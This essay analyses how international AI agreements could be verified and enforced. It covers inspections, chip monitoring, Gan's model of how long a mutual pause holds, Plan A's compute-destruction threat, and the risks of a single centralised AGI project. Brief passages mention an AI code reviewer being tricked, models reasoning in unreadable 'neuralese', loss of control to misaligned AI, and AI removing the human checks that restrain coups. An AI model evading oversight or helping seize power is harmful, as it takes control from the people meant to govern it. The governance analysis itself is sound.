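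Random checks can be effective even when there are few of them. If inspectors check a fraction f of all computations, and a cheat carries out k forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If inspectors check one computation in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of detecting a violation after 1,000 forbidden computations and a more than 99% chance after 5,000. A large training run involves far more than 5,000 computations, so even this light checking should detect it if the records are complete and the test reliably identifies training.

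Some of this equipment would be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the site's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between machines inside the data centre is much heavier, and Cankaya thinks monitoring it would probably have to be phased in.

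Plan A's halt lasts about six months, but Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that checks on development and use in data centres are possible within a few years of serious effort. Unless engineers began well before the deal, the governments would have to extend the halt or let training resume under cruder checks. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the scenario as moving from a crude, hastily made stopgap deal between governments to a mature system, but the stopgap could be in use for a long time.

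A complete halt is easier to check than supervised progress. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* suggests that governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing inside each other's computer systems. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling on capabilities would have to know what each new model can do. This is a strong argument for beginning with a halt, even for people who want AI development to continue.

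### Opening research to scrutiny

Counting chips can't stop research on better algorithms, which let developers build more capable systems with the same hardware. The draft agreement would make some of this research illegal, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether governments could detect anyone still doing it.

Inspections are weakest at catching small experiments. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers this small enough to be effectively undetectable. It corresponds to about 10^21 operations in total, a tenth of the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring training, so even perfect monitoring of declared training runs would miss such experiments.

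Large experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. The number of people to watch may also be manageable. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, though the number to watch would rise to tens of millions if governments included every software engineer.

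He lists 28 possible measures. For secret projects, he gives whistleblowers the highest priority and suggests rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. For known AI companies, he favours automated review of their code, followed by resident auditors like the inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other measures include interviews, international search warrants and signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way.

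Some of these measures are much closer to ready than others. Interviews and resident inspectors have long precedents. Automated code review would require inspectors to know that it covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Lie detectors are unreliable, and Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation. His findings support cautious confidence in inspections of known companies, but much less confidence in detecting a capable government's secret project.

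Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would by itself reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors avoid illegal activities. He calls this figure speculative. However, AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

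Researchers are the most exposed. They could face monitoring software on their computers, questions from foreign officials and perhaps prison for work that was legal a year earlier. Companies would have to let outsiders see their most valuable secrets.

Plan A proposes publishing almost everything, which is nearly the opposite approach. If every company can immediately copy a rival's new algorithm, none has much commercial reason to race for one. Thousands of outsiders could look for violations and criticise arguments that a system is safe. But anyone running a secret project could read the same research, so the AI Futures Project also considers two more closed arrangements. Under *filtered transparency*, auditors and researchers work inside a secure site and release edited reports. Under *algorithmic security*, they stay inside and can tell the outside world almost nothing.

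| Arrangement | Algorithms that leak | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The first column of figures comes from the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* and the other two from *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The calculation behind the middle column attributes half of progress to algorithms and data and half to the compute used to train models. With total transparency, 67% of the algorithms and 10% of the model weights leak, which averages to about 38%. All these numbers are rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. The AI Futures Project still prefers openness, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

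Even the open arrangement keeps model weights secret, partly by limiting the data that leaves a research site to about one megabyte a second. Alexander writes that sending the weights out at that speed would take decades, but that would be true only of a model of hundreds of terabytes. A one-terabyte model, which could have about a trillion parameters, would take 12 days to send if nothing else used the connection. Everything that leaves is also copied to a public database, so the protection depends heavily on someone noticing a leak.

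A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted strict limits on who may learn about advanced algorithms, and officials from both countries in every laboratory. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could secretly use it. One of the scenario's authors replied that restrictions on speech would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging the risks.

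The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose total transparency, because it would help their competitors catch up. China has more to gain from transparency while it is behind. A government that accepted Plan A's inspections might therefore still reject its rules on research.

### Proving compliance without inviting attack

A state won't limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same. But inspections thorough enough to prove this may also show where the rival's forces are and how to destroy them, a problem the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A deal is possible only if some level of inspection proves compliance without endangering the inspected state. Otherwise both sides go on arming, even though both would be better off with a deal.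 One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Iraqi government feared that inspections would make it more vulnerable to its enemies.

Data centres create a similar problem. The sealed systems described above can hide what a data centre computes, but inspectors would still learn its location and details of its power supply, cooling and guards, all of which would be useful to a saboteur. The risk is greater for a country with only a few large sites than for one with hundreds.

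Stopping the most dangerous training before inspections begin can make an attack less attractive. Suppose a government would gain 100 units of benefit from destroying a rival's AI programme and suffer 30 units of harm from the resulting war. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%. Spying alone might give the government a 20% chance, and a full set of inspection reports might raise that to 50%, so inspections would make an attack worthwhile. Now suppose the rival has already stopped its most dangerous training, so destroying its programme would bring only 50 units of benefit. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%, which is more than the 50% chance the government would have with the inspection reports.

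This suggests stopping the largest training runs before handing over detailed information about sites. Each side could check the halt roughly at first, by satellite and by counting chips at sites the other side already knows about. Detailed monitoring would follow, and access to military sites and research would come last. The two governments should also take each step at the same time, since the side that opens up first bears all the risk. But a rough check may miss a violation, so a suspicious government will want detailed inspections before it stops anything. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar dispute over atomic energy in 1946.

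Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, would see some of this exposure as an advantage. But it is an advantage only if both sides are about equally exposed and neither expects to gain by acting first. Neither condition is likely to hold in the first months of inspections, because one country's sites will be better mapped than the other's.

The two plans would expose countries in different ways. A halt requires less access to companies' algorithms, but the draft agreement's research restrictions require much closer surveillance of people. Plan A would let rival governments see nearly all of each other's AI research, but it relies less on interviews and searches. A country that fears losing its technological lead would find Plan A harder to accept, while one that fears foreign officials questioning its scientists might object more to the draft agreement.

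### Agreeing on penalties and acting on evidence

Scher and colleagues propose punishing violations with ordinary international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and with limits on exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them. If those failed, members would disrupt the offending project themselves. These measures could be effective against a small country that depends on imports, but they would be much harder to use against the United States or China, since neither is likely to support a council decision to punish itself. If one of them broke the rules, the other would probably have to act alone, which brings back the dangers of sabotage and war.

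Plan A adds a penalty for leaving the deal that doesn't need a vote. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each would be expected to destroy its machines before the other could seize them. Both would lose their newest compute, so neither would gain much by leaving. Canada and Mongolia would be paid to host the sites, but they would become the first places where a breakdown could turn violent.

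Governments should agree on the penalties before inspections begin, before anyone knows who will be accused. They should also decide which discrepancies require an explanation and which justify sanctions. Otherwise they will argue about the rules and the facts at the same time.

Even when inspections produce good evidence, governments have to decide how to respond. If an inspector reports that 40,000 chips are missing, officials have to judge whether this is an accounting error or part of a secret project. They may have reasons to be lenient, such as a trade deal they want to protect, or reasons to exaggerate, such as an approaching election. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

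The problem gets worse when the rules concern what AI can do. In one episode of the AI Futures Project's scenario, American and Chinese regulators see the same breakthrough but disagree about whether it is dangerous and what they would lose by giving it up. Counting chips more accurately wouldn't settle such a dispute, because the two governments already have the same facts.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman extends this objection to the whole plan, arguing that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that working through a plan in detail exposes problems its supporters hadn't noticed. That is a fair defence of the format, which has produced unusually specific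 answers about chips and data centres. But it has done less to explain why a president or a Politburo would act against its own interests on the basis of an ambiguous report.

Slow decisions also use up the time available to respond. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors take four months to find it, and sanctions or sabotage take another four to stop it. The governments then have four months to agree on what the evidence means. If they take six, the agreement will fail even though the inspections worked.

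## How long a pause can hold and what happens if it fails

The time for such decisions also gets shorter during a pause in AI development, because factories keep making chips while research is stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how fast this time shrinks and when the two sides would stop wanting the agreement. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind, which is close to the present gap between American and Chinese AI. The takeoff is the same as in Gan's model of racing labs. It lasts 18 months at full speed and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists.

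### How long one country can stop alone

A follower makes progress through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Suppose the leader stops completely. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap in capability, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of whatever gap remains. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less left to copy. If the gap was G when the leader stopped, the follower catches up after

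T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where ln is the natural logarithm and u = δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

If the initial gap is 100 points, a follower that is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader gains 16.7 points a month. Suppose about 13.3 of those points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Then δ, the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, is 0.133, and u, the initial ratio of diffusion to research, is about 3.9. The time to catch up, T*, is 12 months, because the follower closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31. If all 16.7 points came from its own research, it would catch up in six months.

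The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to find how much of the follower's progress must depend on diffusion, which is about 80%. The same calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that so much Chinese progress copies American work that slowing American AI is the best way to slow Chinese AI. If he is wrong, the United States could pause for little longer than its lead before China overtook it.

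A leader can stay ahead for longer by slowing down than by stopping. It only has to move as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's calibration runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. In the model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, so the leader could stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

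A leader that slows down alone can also make the world less safe. Gan tests one rule that caps the monthly risk from the leader's AI and another that makes its developers do their research with an older model. If there were no follower, the cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68%. With a follower racing, the cap raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, and the follower then catches up with AI that is just as capable of harm but less safe. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%.

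Better security and tighter chip controls could give the leader more time. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. These gains are modest, and either halving would be very hard to achieve.

### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes work while the leader is still paused. The leader then has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

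In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training frontier models, and this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year of pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. Doubling a in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and a second doubling cuts it to about 5.1. Gan's full calculation, in which research also speeds up as the AI improves, gives 8.61 months after one year of pause and 5.74 after two.

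The time to react could fall by half without any visible change, even if both countries kept every promise and the gap between their best models stayed the same. A rule that inspectors must find any secret project within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

### When the agreement stops being worth its price

Whether the pause lasts also depends on what each government gets out of it. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and assumes that the two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs, with the leader's first:

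| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both governments race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With inspections, a government that discovers a breakout can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because a government gets 1.0 if it races but only 0.6 if it waits while its rival pulls ahead.

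Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw), so a cheat can expect

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Cheating does not pay if this is no more than the 2.5 from cooperating, which requires

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Here 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better cooperation is. The result, 0.383, measures how tempting it is to cheat. A shorter window requires more monitoring to offset it.

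Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff from the agreement from 2.5 to 2.5 − 27m. Racing gives a payoff of 1.0, so a government will join only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The level needed to prevent cheating is 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months, which makes the critical window 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, preventing cheating takes so much monitoring that each country would do better by racing.

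| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed (27 × m) | Gain over racing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

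A cautious government might want to leave the pause earlier. At the start, the monitoring in the table has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. Given these payoffs, that is enough to make a country worse off on average if it cheats, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance of catching a breakout in time to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either government would pay for.

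### How far the date can move

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month after a discovery | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
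| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In the safety research row, the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk that remains during cooperation by about a third. In the game, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

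Halving the cost of monitoring helps even more, and the limit then comes from the pause's scheduled end. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so by month 31.8 only about four months are left, too few for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

A pause is hardest to sustain between closely matched rivals. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, although an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much. This matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would publish nearly all AI research and let other countries catch up before a five-year pause. But compute would grow much more slowly during that pause than in Gan's example. With Plan A's growth rate, Gan's formula for equal countries moves the limit on the pause from month 12.4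 to about month 31, which is still only about half of the five years.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The conclusion that depends least on the chosen numbers is that the window shrinks for as long as compute keeps growing.

How long a pause can hold depends heavily on the assumed risks. The game's 10% and 40% are closer together than the figures from Gan's simulation, which are 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated figures, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat of one credible, until month 10.4. If the full-speed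 risk from the leader's AI is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation gains so little that the agreement is worth keeping for only a few days. Governments have to fear a race enough to make sacrifices to avoid it, but not so much that nobody believes they would return to one.

A breakout might also achieve less than the game assumes. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead gives the follower enough reason to cheat, for example because it could use its better AI against the leader before losing the lead.

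### How much risk a pause removes

In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. Over one year, a mutual pause is hardly safer than a one-sided one. Its main advantage is that it can last longer, because the leader doesn't lose ground. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

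These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the end of the takeoff, perhaps because that country then uses its AI to protect everyone. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country has finished too, the risk is 79% with the 24-month pause and 99% with racing, so the pause still helps, but far less. The difference arises because the follower keeps developing after the leader has finished and, Gan assumes, learns about safety half as fast.

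Gan doesn't argue for either assumption, and the one used for the main results is generous. A country that had just built AI better than any human scientist might be able to stop a rival's dangerous project, but to the rival this would look much like the seizure of power an agreement is meant to prevent. A mutual pause probably reduces the risk, but the 7% figure should not reassure anyone who expects several countries to finish.

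### Chips that make a later race faster

Gan's model covers agreements that fail because someone cheats or complying becomes too burdensome. Agreements could also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a war over Taiwan, after which the two sides would stop letting each other see what their data centres were doing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, equivalent to nearly 7% a year. The same essay puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or forces the others to abandon it, at around 20%.

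If an agreement collapses, the world doesn't go back to where it was. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips that accumulate under Plan A to dry wood stacked in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The post is apparently by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson. Kevin Frazier, who hosted Lawfare's interview with Kokotajlo, credited the phrase to him, and thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also attributes the worry to him.

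Plan A would hold back better algorithms, but the world's compute would still grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The post uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess was about three times as fast. The table applies both estimates to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

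| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Three times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |

Algorithms left unused during a pause would make its collapse more dangerous. Plan A lets companies publish new methods and lets governments forbid the ones that look unsafe. If the deal broke down, anyone could start using all the forbidden methods at once. Forethought adds that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. A government that feared someone else could reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to get there first, so the stockpile of forbidden methods could also help cause the deal to collapse.

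How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But a shortage of compute might otherwise prevent an explosion, in which case the extra chips would create the danger.

The fastest figures are hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research takes time however many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce its result. Compressing a year into 14 hours would require finding a way around every such delay at the first attempt. But even six weeks would leave governments very little time to discover what was happening and agree on a response.

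Researchers could also use the years of the deal to learn how to align AI, so a race in 2035 could be faster than one in 2030 and still less likely to end in disaster. Gan's simulation gives this some support. There, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, which is why long pauses lead to such good outcomes even though compute keeps growing. Developers also don't have to go as fast as their chips allow, though in a race they probably would.

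But the simulation assumes much of what the reply needs to show. It treats safety research as equally productive throughout, and everything learned about today's systems as applicable to later ones. In the model, speed is dangerous only because it leaves less time for safety research. The model omits the risk that people will fail to notice a problem because events are moving too fast, which is a large part of what worries Forethought. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* itself warns that research on one kind of AI may transfer poorly to the next, and that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can do more harm than good.

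### Destroying the extra chips

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal fails, the new data centres are destroyed too, and each side keeps only a reserve of compute, in the same proportions as before the deal. This could be arranged by building the data centres near the rival's border, or by using chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message from the rival country. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wanted destruction to be serious enough that nobody would use it in a dispute over tariffs, but less likely to start a world war than missiles fired at the other side's home territory.

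Forethought doubts that a government would enforce the deal by destroying a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. It would also fall further behind, because its compute would drop from about half of the American total to a tenth. The United States might already have copied its new models and algorithms to a safe place. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could by then make up most of the American economy.

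This is the strongest part of the objection because it doesn't depend on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. China would have to accept certain and enormous losses to prevent a danger its own experts might still dispute. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy before a human had looked at the evidence.

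False alarms are likely because a violation may be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that radar can show whether someone has launched missiles, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. It also criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. A country might also use the mechanism for reasons unrelated to any violation. For example, if China came to depend less on AI than the United States did, it could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

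One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation. That may be true while the stock of new chips is small. As the economy comes to depend on them, governments would need much better ways to resolve disagreements and would be less and less willing to carry out the threat.

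### Capping the growth of compute

It would be simpler not to build the extra chips. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more construction later. It would be much harder to begin with rapid construction and then persuade people to tear down trillions of dollars' worth of equipment.

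A cap on compute would also keep the response window from shrinking, because Gan's window gets shorter only as compute grows. If the follower's compute stayed constant from the start of the pause, its catch-up time would stay somewhat above 12 months, since the 12-month figure already assumes growth during the catch-up. The window would then never fall to the critical 6.89 months. Gan does not study a cap, and a real one would not stop all growth, but even slowing growth would delay the point at which the window reaches that threshold.

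The AI Futures Project wants more compute partly because inspectors can count and guard chips, while a new algorithm can reach a secret project as soon as someone leaks it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that spare compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text instead of "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Forethought accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer as long as the agreement lasts.

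A complete shutdown of AI development would avoid most of these trade-offs if it held. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's creators, who think even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. According to thezvi, they think an agreement can keep its support only if it keeps delivering progress and pays people a share of the proceeds. This is plausible, but they also give their own kind of deal about an even chance of serious trouble within ten years, which is a reason to plan for failure under either approach.

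A cap looks like the better way to begin. It limits the damage from a collapse without relying on anyone to destroy their own economy, and governments can relax it once inspections have been shown to work. Its main weakness is political, because companies would lose their expected growth and China would have to accept its present disadvantage in chips, which Plan A would largely remove.

### Ending a pause on schedule

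A pause can also end on an agreed date. This makes cheating less attractive towards the end, since a follower that can't catch up before the leader restarts gains much less. In Gan's main example, the window stays above the critical 6.89 months until month 18.9. If the pause were due to end within 6.89 months of that point, the approaching restart would protect the leader from then on. By this rough reasoning, a pause of up to about 25 months could hold throughout, while a 36-month pause would have a dangerous stretch in the middle. But the follower could still narrow the gap before the restart, and Gan's game doesn't measure what that would be worth.

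The restart is dangerous for the same reason as a collapse, because developers would go through the most dangerous stage of AI development faster than if they had never stopped. In Gan's model, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months without a pause takes about 11 months after a one-year pause if development resumes at full speed. It takes six and a half months after a two-year pause and less than four after a three-year pause. Developers would go through it with whatever they had learned about safety during the pause.

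They could avoid this by restarting slowly. After a two-year pause, compute in the model is 16 times what it was, so developers would have to put about 3% of it into capability research, instead of the usual 50%, to go no faster than they would have originally. Inspectors would have to check that limit, so inspections would have to continue after the pause ends. If the treaty expired on the same day as the pause, each government would have to assume the other was going at full speed.

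The governments could renew the pause instead, but they would be negotiating with less time to respond to cheating than they had at the start. A promise to renew could also remove the protection that a fixed end date gives. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard as the pause goes on, so that inspectors have to find a violation faster in the second year than in the first. The parties would do better to write that into the original agreement, because a government already thinking of leaving would have little reason to accept stricter inspections later.

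## How a central project could be captured or fail

A government could avoid having to inspect its AI companies by merging them into one project. It would then directly control its country's most powerful technology, possibly before anyone had worked out how to keep the project itself under control. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and their strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

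They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but there is room for a second if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. Governments will want a large role for military reasons, but they can get it through contracts and partnerships with several companies.

### The case for a single project

Competing companies have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them would end domestic competition. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites Anthropic's safety policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could adopt one set of danger levels at which training must stop, and no domestic rival would gain by ignoring them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise.

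A single project could also be more secure, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and closer help from the government. Without that help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models, according to a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

Pooling the country's chips might also lengthen the American lead over China. Forethought points out that speeding up early could then reduce racing, because a longer lead could let the United States slow down later, when AI is passing human level and safety work is most valuable.

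These benefits may be smaller than they look. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a year-long pause.

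How much these doubts matter depends on how likely one thinks we are to lose control of AI. Suppose a merger cut that risk by three-tenths but added four percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% would expect the merger to remove three points of it, less than the four it adds, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect the merger to remove fifteen. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. They also accept that they would be wrong if only a single project could keep its models secure, or if regulation failed to restrain competing companies.

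### Losing the other developers

When a company announces that its newest model is safe, its competitors employ experts who can check the claim and have a reason to dispute it if it is false. If the companies merged into a central project, most of those experts would work for it. Outsiders would also have weaker AI tools, because a project without competitors has no commercial need to sell its best systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation usually puts less effort into red-teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI misbehave) than a whole industry does. After many model releases, the public has found faults that the developers' testers missed.

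The project would also be an obvious target for theft. Some weaknesses grow with the number of projects, because each has its own security system. Others grow with the total number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several smaller ones combined. Foreign governments would try harder to steal its models, and might start before the new security was ready. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep models away from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

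A single technical mistake could affect everything the project builds. Suppose any developer has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw in its AI. With three independent developers, the chance that at least one misses a flaw is 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. One project is therefore safer than three if a single flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but three are much safer if sound systems can contain a flawed one. Sound systems could probably contain a flawed one of about their own ability, but perhaps not one that was far ahead of them. Real developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they are more likely to make the same mistake than the example suggests.

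Even a well-designed project would probably have a bad first year. Safety researchers would have to move to secure sites, wait for clearances and learn to work with unfamiliar models. Some, especially foreign citizens, might never be allowed to join. Managers would be under pressure to show that the merger was worthwhile, which is easier with a more capable model than with a better safety test.

The US government made a merger of this kind in 2003, when it formed the Department of Homeland Security from 22 agencies. One of them, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, handled Hurricane Katrina badly two years later. Critics blamed the merger, which they said had taken away staff, money and authority, though the agency had other problems too. An AI merger would also delay work, and a six-month delay would use up most of the average American lead over China in recent years. Stopping the largest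 training runs until the safety teams were working again would be safer, but a government worried about China would be reluctant to do that.

### How a few people could take control

In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, worried in an email that Elon Musk could become a dictator if he controlled the company that controlled AGI. The political economist Andy Hall recalls this episode in an essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He distinguishes a company too powerful for anyone to regulate from a government that controls an all-powerful model.

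A merged project would combine these two dangers. At present, a president who wanted to misuse frontier AI might need help from several companies, and if a company executive tried to seize power, the government could turn to the company's competitors. Forethought argues that a government can work more closely with one project than with many, partly because there is only one president. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and each side would be less able to restrain the other.

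In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain why advanced AI would make it easier to seize power. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, so a ruler who loses the support of enough of these people falls. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that dependence.

Suppose that a coup needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, that chance rises to 95%.

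Full automation would also make smaller abuses easier. *Liberty by Design* points out that institutions often avoid breaking the law because employees might refuse to take part or might tell the public. Most soldiers would also refuse to fire on civilians. A fully automated institution would lack these restraints.

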